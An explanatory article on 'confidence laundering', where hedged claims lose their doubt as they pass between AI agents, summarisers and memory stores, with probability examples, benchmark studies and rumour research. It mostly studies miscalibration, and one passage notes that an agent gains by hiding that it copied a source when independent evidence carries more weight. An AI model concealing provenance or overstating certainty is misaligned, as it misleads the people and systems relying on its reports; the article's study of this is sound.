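# Confidence laundering in chains of AI agents

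## What confidence laundering is

Confidence laundering happens when a claim is stated with more certainty as it passes from one part of an AI system to another, although no part has checked it. It occurs in systems that combine several language models, search tools and databases, each working from the previous one's output. A doubtful report can end up stated as fact, and whoever acts on it often cannot see that anyone doubted it.

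In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses AI agents to monitor its supply of a component. A search agent reads the trade press and writes, "One trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part." A summariser shortens this to "The supplier may have stopped making the part." A memory store, which keeps notes for later use, records "Supplier stopped production." A week later, a planner reads the record and orders a replacement from another firm. Each rewording looks like ordinary tidying, but the planner spent money based on one report, which the search agent had hedged and nobody had checked with the supplier.

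### Agents, handoffs and memory

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, often with tools such as a search engine. The AI company Anthropic gave a similar definition in a June 2025 article, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, which described agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A pipeline is the arrangement of agents, tools and memory stores. A handoff occurs when one component passes its output to the next. The supplier chain has three handoffs.

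Some developers use "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for programmers, uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. If a research assistant calls a summariser and keeps control of the final answer, OpenAI calls the summariser a tool. Whether a doubt is preserved depends less on which agent controls the answer than on which text is passed along. According to OpenAI, the receiving agent in a handoff gets the entire conversation history by default, though a developer can filter it. A planner with that history could still read the search agent's original sentence.

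Many designs have good reason to send much less. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an agent that reads a full order history and sends the main agent only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that irrelevant detail does not crowd the main agent's working text. Shortening text this much means leaving things out, and a hedge is easy to cut because the sentence is still grammatical and about the same topic without it.

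A memory store carries information from one step or session to a later one. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two commercial products, mem0 and LangMem, in which a language model rewrites conversation into short standalone "facts". In one case, mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". A store can also keep every message word for word, as Kwon's comparison store did, which preserves the word "mentioned".

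### Three kinds of hedge

A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, second-hand or unchecked. Kwon sorts hedges into three kinds:

- modal hedges, such as "probably", "may" and "might", which bear on how likely the claim is;
- hearsay hedges, such as "reportedly", "someone said" and "rumor has it", which show that the speaker has the claim from somebody else;
- explicit non-verification, such as "unverified", "not confirmed" and "never checked", which records that nobody has tested the claim.

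One kind of hedge cannot replace another. "Reportedly" gives no probability, because it fits a statement by the supplier's finance director and a rumour from a rival equally well. "Never checked" is compatible with near certainty, since most people are nearly certain that their office is still standing this morning without having checked. The search agent's sentence contained a hearsay hedge ("one trade report suggests") and a modal one ("may"). The summariser dropped the hearsay hedge, and the memory store dropped the "may". No component wrote "nobody has asked the supplier", which would probably have helped the planner most, because it shows what to do next.

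Hearsay also covers sources of very different reliability. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how research agents handle weak sources, reserves "testimony" for a report from someone who directly established the fact and uses "hearsay" for one that has passed through at least one intermediary who did not. If the trade reporter saw the idle production line, the report is testimony; if the reporter repeated a competitor's remark, it is hearsay. The search agent's sentence doesn't indicate which it is. In the test, an agent may flatly assert only what it has direct or verified evidence for. It must attribute a first-hand report to its source, hedge a relayed or unverified report, and mark an inference as an inference. The paper presents these rules as a conservative convention for its own test. Under them, no component in the example was permitted to write "Supplier stopped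 production."

### Truth, warrant and expressed confidence

The definition depends on distinguishing three things that ordinary talk of "reliable information" conflates: truth, warrant and expressed confidence. The claim is true if the supplier has in fact stopped making the part. Its warrant is the observations and valid reasoning that support it. Its expressed confidence is how sure it appears, whether from its wording, a number attached to it or the way a component acts on it. Between the search agent's sentence and the stored record, expressed confidence rose considerably, but the warrant was still a single trade report and the facts about the supplier had not changed.

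Confidence laundering is a rise in the confidence with which a claim is presented or treated, across a handoff, with no new warrant.

If the summariser had found a discontinuation notice on the supplier's own website, "stopped" would have been a fair word, and the same change of text would not count as confidence laundering. A component can also sometimes be justified in dropping a hedge on grounds it already has, depending on how much confidence the relayed claim deserves in the first place.

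The words "or treated" cover a planner that reads "may have stopped" and behaves as if it had read "has stopped". The hedge is still in the text, but the planner acts without regard to it. Acting on a doubtful claim is often sensible, however. If a spare part costs little and an idle assembly line is very expensive, a planner should order the replacement on a one-in-five chance. It helps to compare what the planner does with what it would have done had the claim been certain. A planner that orders the same quantity, cancels the old contract and skips the phone call in both cases is ignoring the doubt.

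A language model also has something like an internal degree of confidence, which may differ from the confidence it expresses. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two tests of expressed confidence. The first checks whether it faithfully represents the internal confidence, so that it stays the same when somebody rephrases the question. The second checks whether it tracks the truth. Both tests examine one model's report at one moment. A test for laundering has to compare what went into a handoff with what came out, because laundering is a change between two moments.

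Jiao and colleagues made such a comparison with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They wrote 100 sets of web pages about fictional subjects, with every page in a set repeating a claim that rested on a single weak origin. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 correctly. The next step in the pipeline called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers when it received only GPT-4o's written summary, and in 3 when the summary came with GPT-4o's own label. GPT-4o had made the right judgement but its summary didn't convey it, which distinguishes this failure from simple overconfidence.

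### Two uses of the term

The phrase "confidence laundering" is slightly older than its use for chains of agents. Kelly (2025), in *The Epistemic Suite*, proposed twenty "lenses" for examining the output of language models, including a "Confidence Laundering Detector". For Kelly, laundering occurs when a model presents uncertainty as confident knowledge, and a single answer from one model is enough. In Kelly's example, an assistant writes that a patient "will" experience some outcome when the evidence only supports a probability. The lens would flag the verb and recommend "may", an explicit qualifier or the base rate. Kelly also suggests removing a key piece of evidence to see whether the model's answer stays just as confident.

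Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, locate the failure in the handoff between components. In an "uncertain decision handoff", an agent settles on an intermediate decision while still unsure, then passes the result to another component that will build on it or carry it out. Laundering occurs when the result looks so clean that the receiver trusts it too much. A complete tool call (an instruction to run a piece of software) looks ready to run, and a neatly filled database field looks as if someone validated it. Shi and colleagues describe this as mistaking procedural validity for reliability. They distinguish it from psychological overconfidence because the format of the exchange produces it.

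The two uses cover different cases. Kelly's lens applies to text, where the signs are categorical statements, missing hedges and an authoritative tone. Search queries and purchase orders never contain hedges, so a missing hedge in one is not evidence of laundering. Kelly's sense does cover a lone chatbot that overstates a prognosis to a patient, which Shi and colleagues leave out. The definition in terms of warrant, like theirs, requires a handoff. It gives more room than theirs to claims that began outside the system, such as a rumour in the trade press, where the doubt was in the source before any agent made a decision.

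Several related terms are in use. A United Nations University article describes "intellectual laundering", in which context shrinks and confidence grows at every transfer. Jiao and colleagues study "source-dependence citation laundering", where an agent mistakes several pages that repeat one weak source for independent confirmation. They note that a rival benchmark uses "citation laundering" for an overstated claim that cites a relevant but weaker passage. "Semantic laundering" concerns whether passing a model's guess through a tool turns it into evidence.

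### Why a near-tie and a sure choice can look the same

Shi and colleagues support their account with a short formal argument. Suppose an agent has to choose one of three search queries. Before it chooses, its state is a probability distribution π over the three. The interface, meaning the required format for the agent's output, accepts only one query. It therefore acts as a function Φ that maps the distribution to a single item, here the most probable query.

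An agent that gives the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 sends the same query as one that gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. So Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) although π₁ and π₂ are very different, which makes Φ a many-to-one function. Shi and colleagues measure the loss by entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. The confident agent's distribution has an entropy of about 0.33 bits and the hesitant agent's about 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. Once either agent commits to a single query, the entropy is zero.

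The receiver therefore cannot recover the difference from the query alone. The query is identical in the two cases, so any method of estimating risk from it must return the same estimate for both. Shi and colleagues accept that a receiver may notice other warning signs, such as thin search results, but they call this re-estimating uncertainty rather than inheriting it. In the supplier example, a memory record with one field for "active" or "stopped" has the same effect. The field would read "stopped" whether the confidence behind it was 95 percent or barely above 50 percent.

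The mathematics is sound, but it proves only that information is lost, not that the receiver then trusts the item too much, as the name "confidence laundering" suggests. A receiver that knows the format is lossy could allow for the loss. If half of all queries came from agents like the confident one and half from agents like the hesitant one, the receiver could treat each query as having a 65 or 66 percent chance of being the right choice. That estimate would be correct on average, though wrong for each individual query. Laundering occurs only if the receiver treats every query as if it came from the confident agent.

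Doubt about what to do also differs from doubt about what is true. An agent may be unsure which of three queries to run because all three ask the same question and would find the same page. Its entropy is then high even though nothing is at risk. Shi and colleagues say that their measure does not capture every kind of loss, and this seems to be the most important case where it can mislead.

Shi and colleagues did check that a model's uncertainty is hard to recover from its final answer in practice. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, use web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several sources. They sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the model as uncertain when the answers varied widely in meaning. A predictor that saw only the final answer ranked an uncertain case above a stable one about 62 percent of the time (an AUROC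 of 0.618), compared with 50 percent for guessing. This supports the claim about lost information for one small model, but it does not measure over-trust. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents should pass along "latent uncertainty", a trace of their internal state.

### Neighbouring failures

Since laundering concerns warrant, a true claim can be laundered. Suppose the supplier really had closed the line. The planner's order would turn out well and the record "Supplier stopped production" would be accurate, but its certainty would still have come from two rounds of shortening, and the same process would have produced the same record from a false rumour. A false claim can also pass through the whole pipeline without being laundered. Suppose the trade report was wrong, and every component passed on "one trade report suggests the supplier may have stopped making the part". The planner reads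 this, calls to check, and learns that the part is still in production.

Hallucination usually means inventing content. If the search agent had made up the trade report, that would be a hallucination, even if later agents relayed it carefully. Jiao and colleagues distinguish laundering from hallucination with the example of an agent that reports a fictional town's founding date, 1204, as widely documented when every page traces back to an anonymous forum post that admits to guessing. The agent found the date in its sources, and the date "may even be correct". The distinction depends on how hallucination is defined, though. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any false or unsupported content that a model presents as true, which would include many laundered claims.

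Semantic drift changes what a claim is about. "One trade report suggests the supplier may have closed its factory" keeps both hedges but gets the subject wrong. Real chains mix semantic drift with confidence laundering, and so does the invented one. Its "stopped production" drops both "may" and "the part", so a reader could think the whole firm has shut. An example from Shi and colleagues also mixes the two. Search results credit the soundtrack of *The Dark Knight* to Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, and the agent passes on "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack." Shi and colleagues present this as uncertainty laundered into confidence, which is fair, since the agent may have been unsure which composer the question meant. But the agent also left out Howard, and restoring a "probably" would not correct that.

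Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and actual results, and it normally shows only over many cases. A search agent that reports 90 percent confidence about discontinued parts but is right 60 percent of the time is miscalibrated, even if no other component reads its reports. Hu and colleagues treat many failures, including hallucination and sycophancy, as facets of miscalibration, and a laundered falsehood would easily fit their scheme. They offer the scheme as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the sole root cause. The cause matters for repair, because training the search agent to write "60 percent" does not help if the summariser deletes the number.

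Hu and colleagues describe sycophancy as a model abandoning what it knows to agree with a user's mistaken premise. For example, a purchasing manager asks the planner, "They've closed that line, haven't they?", and the planner agrees, although it has just read a current catalogue that lists the part. In the supplier chain, by contrast, nobody wanted a particular answer, and the planner had no better evidence to abandon.

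## How much confidence a relayed claim deserves

An agent that receives the claim "the supplier may have stopped making the part" can make a mistake by dropping the "may" without grounds, or by keeping it after somebody has phoned the supplier and settled the matter. To recognize either mistake, we need to know how much confidence the claim deserves at that point in the pipeline, which we can calculate with probability theory in simple cases.

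### When a hedge may be dropped

An agent may drop a hedge when the claim has enough support to be stated without it. That support can come from new evidence, such as a discontinuation notice from the supplier, or from an independent check. Calling the supplier's sales desk is an independent check because the desk doesn't rely on the trade press for information about its own products. Asking another model to reread the trade report would catch a misreading, but it wouldn't test whether the report is right about the supplier.

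An agent can also justify removing a hedge by validly deriving the claim from firm premises. Suppose the search agent writes that the stock will "probably" last four weeks. If the warehouse database shows 400 units and the factory uses exactly 100 a week, a later agent can do the division and delete "probably". A derivation from doubtful premises doesn't help, because the doubt carries over to the conclusion.

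An agent should weaken a hedge only as much as new evidence justifies. Another trade report with its own informant might justify changing "may have stopped" to "has probably stopped". After the phone call, "the supplier confirms that it has stopped" is better than "it has stopped", because the reader can still see who made the claim. An agent can also remove a hedge honestly by making a smaller claim. "A trade magazine has reported a stoppage" needs no hedge, because it is true whether or not the production line is running.

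Some hedges are boilerplate. Suppose the search agent adds "this information may be inaccurate" to everything it writes, including a postal address copied from an official register. The phrase appears beside true and false claims alike, so it carries no information about any one of them. Deleting it isn't laundering if the reader knows the agent's habit, because that reader is no more confident after the deletion than before. A count of hedging words would wrongly flag the deletion as laundering. The summariser has to know the habit too, and it can't distinguish an automatic "may" from a considered one in a single message. A developer who knows that the phrase is automatic can state it once for the whole source.

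Other hedges belong to claims that no decision depends on. If a profile of the supplier gives its founding date as "around 1987" and the summariser writes "in 1987", that is laundering, but it doesn't harm a planner who only wants parts. However, a summariser rarely knows what later readers will want. "Supplier stopped production" also went unused in memory for a week before it became a load-bearing claim, meaning one that a decision depends on and for which nobody consults another source. Careless wording is tolerable in a text that one person reads and discards, but much less so in a stored record. If space is short, leaving out the founding date is safer than making it look exact.

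### Chains of witnesses

Suppose that nobody adds any evidence and a claim simply passes from agent to agent. The claim is a yes or a no: the supplier has stopped making the part, or it has not. Each agent passes on what it received with probability r and reverses it with probability 1 − r, independently of the others. Let pₙ be the probability that the answer is correct after n relays. The next relay can produce a correct answer in two ways: the answer was correct and the agent kept it, or it was wrong and the agent reversed it. So

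pₙ₊₁ = r pₙ + (1 − r)(1 − pₙ).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives pₙ₊₁ − 1/2 = (2r − 1)(pₙ − 1/2). Each relay therefore multiplies the distance from a coin toss by 2r − 1. If the answer was correct at the start, then

pₙ = 1/2 + (2r − 1)ⁿ/2.

With r = 0.9, the probability is 0.90 after one relay, 0.82 after two and about 0.66 after five. After twenty it is 0.51.

The English philosopher Locke argued in Book IV of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that a report loses force at each remove from the original witness. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Laplace calculated this loss for an incident relayed through a chain of twenty witnesses, each with a reliability of 9/10. He multiplied the reliabilities and concluded that the probability of the incident is less than 1/8 (0.9²⁰ is about 0.12).

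Laplace's 0.12 is far below the 0.51 that the yes/no formula gives for the same twenty witnesses, because he multiplied, which gives the chance that no witness made a mistake. In a yes/no chain, two mistakes cancel, so the answer is also correct after an even number of mistakes. Mistakes cancel less often when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose the message names one of ten suppliers, and an agent that errs picks one of the other nine at random. After five relays, each accurate with probability 0.9, the name is correct with probability 0.60, close to the 0.59 that multiplication gives.

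These figures describe how accurately a message is passed on. The probability that the supplier has really stopped making the part also depends on how common such stoppages are. If one part in ten goes out of production, the first agent in the chain knew the truth, and "stopped" arrives after five relays that are each accurate with probability 0.9, the chance of a stoppage is only 18 percent. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

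Real pipelines also break the formula's assumptions. A program that copies messages word for word has r = 1, so five copies lose nothing. Summarisers may repeat the same kind of mistake. If each tends to delete "may", their errors all push towards certainty and don't cancel out. Few developers know r for their own agents, so 0.66 is best read as a baseline for noisy relays.

### Inference in stages

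Agents in a pipeline often do more than repeat a claim: each draws a conclusion from the previous agent's conclusion. Suppose a search agent puts the probability that the supplier has stopped making the part at 0.7. Call that claim E. A stock agent then considers whether distributors will run out this quarter, which is claim H. It estimates an 80 percent chance if the supplier has stopped and a 20 percent chance if it has not. Writing P(H|E) for the probability of H given E, the correct calculation includes both possibilities:

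P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Next, a scheduling agent estimates whether the assembly line will stop. If a stoppage has a probability of 0.8 when the stock agent's conclusion is true and 0.2 when it is false, as in the previous step, its overall probability is 0.57. A sales agent that uses the same two probabilities to estimate whether a customer's order will be late gets 0.54. This final conclusion is only slightly more likely than not, even though every link is fairly strong.

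An agent that treats the previous conclusion as settled leaves out the second half of the sum. The stock agent reads "the supplier has stopped" and reports 0.80. The scheduling agent reads "distributors will run out" and reports 0.80, and the sales agent does the same. None of these reports looks overconfident by itself, because 0.80 would be correct if the preceding conclusion were certain. The overstatement grows from 18 percentage points at the stock agent to 26 at the sales agent.

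The calculation assumes that each conclusion depends on the earlier evidence only through the conclusion just before it. Johnson and Halpin (1974) made the same assumption in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, when they designed a system for US Army analysts. They added that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. The weakest step does limit how far the original evidence can shift a conclusion, but it doesn't limit how probable the conclusion is. If the customer's order is 90 percent likely to be late even when the assembly line keeps running, then it will probably be late however doubtful the news about the supplier. A pipeline that gave each conclusion the lowest confidence of any step would understate the chance of a late order in this case.

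### The best-guess error in people

In the early 1970s, psychologists studied the habit of treating an uncertain step as settled. Steiger and Gettys wrote about "best guess errors" in 1972, and Gettys, Kelly and Peterson followed with *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (1973). *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) described two shortcuts that people might take with an unreliable report. In the "as if" approach, they treat the report as perfectly reliable. In the "best guess" approach, they concentrate on the most likely state of affairs, largely ignore the others, and then adjust the estimate for the source's reliability. An agent that deletes "reportedly" pushes the next agent towards the "as if" approach, because nothing in the text now suggests that the source might be wrong.

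Johnson and Halpin tested inference in stages on 18 enlisted men. In each of 24 problems, the men estimated how likely an unidentified army division was to be of each of three types. The evidence concerned the division itself, one of its battalions or one of its companies. Evidence about the division added no intermediate stages. Evidence about a battalion added one, because the men had to reason from battalion to division. Evidence about a company added two, because they had to reason from company to battalion and then to division.

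As the number of stages rose, the soldiers' estimates became more extreme relative to the correct Bayesian ones. Their estimates varied with the strength of the links, so they took the links into account but underestimated how much the evidence weakens from stage to stage. Johnson and Halpin report the direction of this error but not its size.

In Johnson's experiment on unreliable sources, 22 enlisted men newly trained as image interpreters read reports from sources of known reliability, chose the more likely of two hypotheses and gave odds. Most of their odds were too cautious. But as reliability fell, the odds fell more slowly than they should have, and for the least reliable sources they were generally too high. The men seem to have judged what a report would be worth if it were true, then scaled that down in proportion to the source's reliability. Their answers had an average correlation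 of 0.65 with a simple rule of this kind and 0.80 with a variant of it, compared with 0.31 for the correct rule.

Scaling down sounds reasonable, so it is worth seeing why it fails. Johnson separates an event D from a report of it, D*, and calculates the chance of receiving the report if H is true:

P(D*|H) = P(D*|D)P(D|H) + P(D*|not D)P(not D|H).

Suppose a production line is idle with probability 0.9 if the supplier has stopped making the part and 0.1 if it has not. A trade reporter describes the line correctly 60 percent of the time. The probability that the reporter says the line is idle is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if the supplier has stopped, and 0.42 if it has not, so the report favours a stoppage by about 1.4 to 1. Scaling down the evidence by the reporter's accuracy would instead multiply the 9 to 1 ratio for an idle line by 0.6, giving 5.4 to 1. For somebody who began with even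 odds, the correct probability of a stoppage is 58 percent, but scaling down gives 84 percent.

If a source is right 60 percent of the time, its report of an idle line can never shift the odds of a stoppage by more than a factor of 1.5, even if an idle line would prove the stoppage. Unreliability therefore weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. Johnson mentions earlier experiments by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts in which people apparently failed to see this. In an agent pipeline, the word "reportedly" matters most when a claim would be decisive if true.

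As a remedy, Johnson and Halpin proposed that people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer combine the judgements. In a trial, intelligence officers with such a system tended to identify an opponent's actual plan earlier than officers without it. The comparison may have favoured the system, because the experimenters supplied the probabilities for the intermediate stages. The method would also suit a pipeline of AI agents, since ordinary code can combine the probabilities the agents supply.

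### One source counted twice

A different error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the trade report is three times as likely to appear if the supplier has stopped making the part as if it has not, a likelihood ratio of 3. A planner who starts from even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Then a news site rewrites the trade report, and another search agent finds the rewrite. If the planner treats the rewrite as a second source, it multiplies by three again and arrives at 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The correct figure is still 75 percent, because the site would have repeated the report whether or not it was true. Scientists can make the same mistake when many papers cite one another for a single weak finding.

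The agents' messages may contain no sign of the problem. If two agents each send only "75 percent", the right combined figure is 75 percent when both read the same report and 90 percent when they read independent ones, so no formula that uses only the two numbers can be right in both cases. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) treats this as a question of sufficiency, meaning whether a message format preserves the information that a joint prediction needs. Even if an agent chooses its evidence well and the receiver reasons well, the prediction will suffer when the format has no room for the source.

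Many reports are only partly independent, as when two journalists interview the same ill-informed foreman on different days. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight such reports deserve. It uses artificial cases with a hidden yes/no fact and two sources, each of which issues three reports. Any single report is right 65 percent of the time. The dependence between a source's reports, δ, ranges from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they are always identical. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and the probability they support if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The last column shows the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, gave them.

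| Dependence δ | Correct weight | Probability from an even start | Haiku's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku gave too much weight even to independent reports, so double counting doesn't explain all of the excess weight. But when the reports were fully dependent, it counted three copies of one report as nearly three separate reports. That would raise a starting probability of 50 percent to 86 percent, when the correct figure is 65 percent. These weights come from fitting a formula to Haiku's answers, and the fit is rough at the middle levels of dependence.

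Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave almost exactly the correct weights at the middle levels. Every model's prompt included how the reports arose and how dependent they were. Strong current models can evidently do this arithmetic when given those facts, so their errors are more likely to come from a pipeline that doesn't pass on which reports share a source.

Developers sometimes tell a model to count each source once, which is right for exact copies but discards evidence when a source's reports are partly independent. Shao and colleagues gave models this instruction and measured the squared distance between their answers and the correct probability. At δ = 0, Opus and Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku did worse with the instruction at δ =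 0 and better at δ = 1. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, followed it in only 165 of the 744 cases at δ = 0 and still improved slightly, apparently because its unaided answers had stayed too close to its starting probability. Developers should therefore know whether the reports are copies before using the instruction, and test it on the model they plan to use.

Dependence also limits how much extra agents can add. When k numerical estimates have normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent estimates, a result Shao and colleagues take from the statistical literature. With a correlation of 0.3, three estimates are worth about 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth about 2.7, and no number of them is worth as many as 3.4.

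### Combining estimates when the dependence is unknown

Engineers who build networks of sensors and robots have long had this problem. One robot's estimate can travel around the network and return to that robot looking like new information. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a cautious rule for combining estimates when nobody knows how correlated their errors are.

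The rule works with precision, which is one divided by the variance. Two independent estimates with precisions Λ₁ and Λ₂ have a combined precision of Λ₁ + Λ₂. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

Λ = ωΛ₁ + (1 − ω)Λ₂,

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and the user typically picks the value that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. The combined estimate uses the same weights. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022), a paper on teams of robots, shows that this average equals the full sum minus an allowance for what the two estimates might have in common. Because the weights add up to one, combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing.

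Suppose two agents each estimate that the supplier has 40 days of stock left, with a standard deviation of 10 days. If their errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 7 days. Covariance intersection leaves it at 10, which is correct if both agents read the same trade report but too cautious if they had separate informants. For a single quantity, this method just keeps the more precise estimate. It is more useful when the estimates cover several quantities. If one agent knows the stock well and the other knows the delivery date well, the combined estimate keeps much of the precision of both.

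In return for this waste, covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, whatever the unknown correlation, according to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, a review of the method. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which applies such ideas to AI agents, states that the method works when the uncertainty of each estimate is known and only the relation between them is unknown. Laundering breaks that condition. If a summariser has changed "40 days, give or take 20" to "40 days, give or take 2", covariance intersection will use the false margin as given and, for a single quantity, select that estimate over one that correctly reports a wider margin.

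If we know even part of how the evidence behind different claims overlaps, we can combine the claims less cautiously. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that provenance, the record of where each claim came from, can supply that knowledge. It also warns that an agent gains by hiding that it copied if the system gives independent evidence more influence.

### Agreement among agents that have communicated

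Some developers put one question to several agents, take the most common answer and use its share of the votes as a measure of confidence. If 18 of 20 agents agree, the answer appears 90 percent likely to be correct. Relying on this measure becomes risky once the agents have seen one another's answers. *PACE* (2026) shows formally that, in the extreme case where agents imitate their peers, the accuracy of a vote falls towards that of a single answer.

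Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured the effect with 20 agents, made by combining five prompting styles with four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4). The agents answered questions from five benchmarks under five arrangements. In one, they worked alone. In a chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers. In a debate, each agent saw the others' initial answers and could revise its own. In a hub, the agents sent all their answers to one central agent, and in a tree, they passed them up through several layers.

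The chain did the most to make agents succeed and fail together, raising the correlation between two agents' results by about 0.18 compared with working alone. Debate raised it by 0.12, the tree by 0.07, and the hub, whose outer agents never see one another, by 0.01. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 32 percent of the agents that were right alone went wrong in the chain, while only 9 percent of those that were wrong alone became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points, which implies that most agents were wrong at first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 6 percent of the agents that were right alone went wrong in the chain, and 55 percent of those that were wrong became right.

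The gap between vote share and accuracy averaged 19.5 percentage points in the chain, the largest of the five arrangements. This is fairly weak evidence against communication, because agents working alone were almost as badly calibrated, at 18.0 points, and debate did better than either, at 14.6. The chain's gap also varied greatly between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues explain that vote share can understate or overstate accuracy. When agents work alone, the wrong ones often scatter over many different answers, so a modest majority can be more reliable than it looks. When they communicate, they can converge on one wrong answer. Subtracting a fixed amount from every vote share would therefore correct some cases and worsen others.

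Their method, CAGE-CAL, estimates confidence from how the agents came to agree. It represents the agents as a network whose links record who saw whose answer and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on similar training questions. Further connections group agents that share a model, a prompting style or an answer. A matching network represents the same agents each answering the question alone. A trained neural network compares the two and estimates the probability that the most common answer is correct.

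CAGE-CAL reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.0 points for raw vote share to 5.6, although a simple statistical rescaling of the vote share reduced it to 7.0. CAGE-CAL improved more clearly at separating right answers from wrong ones, ranking a correct panel answer above an incorrect one about 84 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for vote share. The figure was still 82 percent for arrangements absent from its training. When Huang and colleagues used it to choose which arrangement to trust for each question, accuracy was 67.2 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best fixed arrangement.

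A version of CAGE-CAL that used only the network of communicating agents scored 81.3 percent on the ranking test. Adding the comparison with agents working alone, which gives the method its name, raised this only to 81.9. Most of the improvement came from knowing how the agents were connected and which tended to fail together. A developer might reasonably skip the comparison, since it requires running every agent a second time. CAGE-CAL also needs training questions with known answers and takes the benchmark's name as an input, so its results don't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar kind of task.

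Asking agents how sure they are is a poor way to judge whether a claim is correct. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a study of debates between similar agents, confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first round but only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 63 percent of the time, and those given with 0.9 or more about 58 percent. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case on GSM-Hard, a mathematics benchmark. After debating their answers, agents running Mistral's Ministral model had an average confidence of 98 out of 100, but only 14 percent of the answers were right. Debate was not the only cause, because the agents' stated confidence had almost no relation to correctness even before the debate.

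## How people lose doubt when they retell and cite

People passed claims along in chains long before AI agents did. Psychologists have studied how rumours pass from person to person, and other researchers have studied how claims pass from one author to the next through citations. An experimenter can record each retelling of a rumour, and a reader can trace a citation back to its origin, so we can often see where a doubt was dropped.

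### Rumours in the laboratory

In 1902 the German psychologist William Stern had people pass a story down a line by word of mouth, each telling it only once and without explaining it. The story reached the last person shorter and altered. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman made the method famous in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person looked at a picture and described it from memory to someone who had not seen it, and each listener then described it to the next. About 70 percent of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings, according to the psychology encyclopedia on Fandom.

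Allport and Postman described three changes that happen together. Levelling is the loss of detail, which makes the story shorter and easier to tell. Sharpening is the added emphasis on the details that remain. Assimilation is when tellers change details to fit what they already expect or believe. One of the pictures shows a white man holding a razor and arguing with a Black man on an underground train. In more than half of the chains that started from it, somebody eventually said the Black man was holding the razor. The earlier supplier example shows levelling, because "one trade report suggests" disappeared, and sharpening, because little except "stopped" remained.

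These experiments don't show that doubt disappears faster than content. A person who has just looked at a picture has little to hedge, so the 70 percent is a loss of content. The method may also exaggerate distortion, since each person hears the story once, from one teller, and cannot ask questions. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour outside the laboratory. People passed it on far more when the issue was important, but the researchers found "absolutely no indication" that anyone had distorted it. In ordinary life, a listener can ask a speaker to explain and compare versions from several friends. A planner that reads a single record in a memory store can do neither, so in this respect a pipeline is more like the laboratory chain than like gossip.

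### Certainty fades while the belief survives

In *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors*, Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011) found that people usually pass on what they believe but often fail to pass on how sure they are of it.

One of their four experiments used a rumour that a restaurant put worm meat in its burgers. The first people in the chain learned that the person spreading the story was very unsure of it. That doubt disappeared along the chain, and people became much less willing to eat there, according to *The corporate game of ‘telephone’* (2011), a summary from the Kellogg School of Management, where Rucker taught. In another experiment, people passed on a confident hotel recommendation. The message stayed favourable, but the certainty behind it faded, and people became less inclined to book a room.

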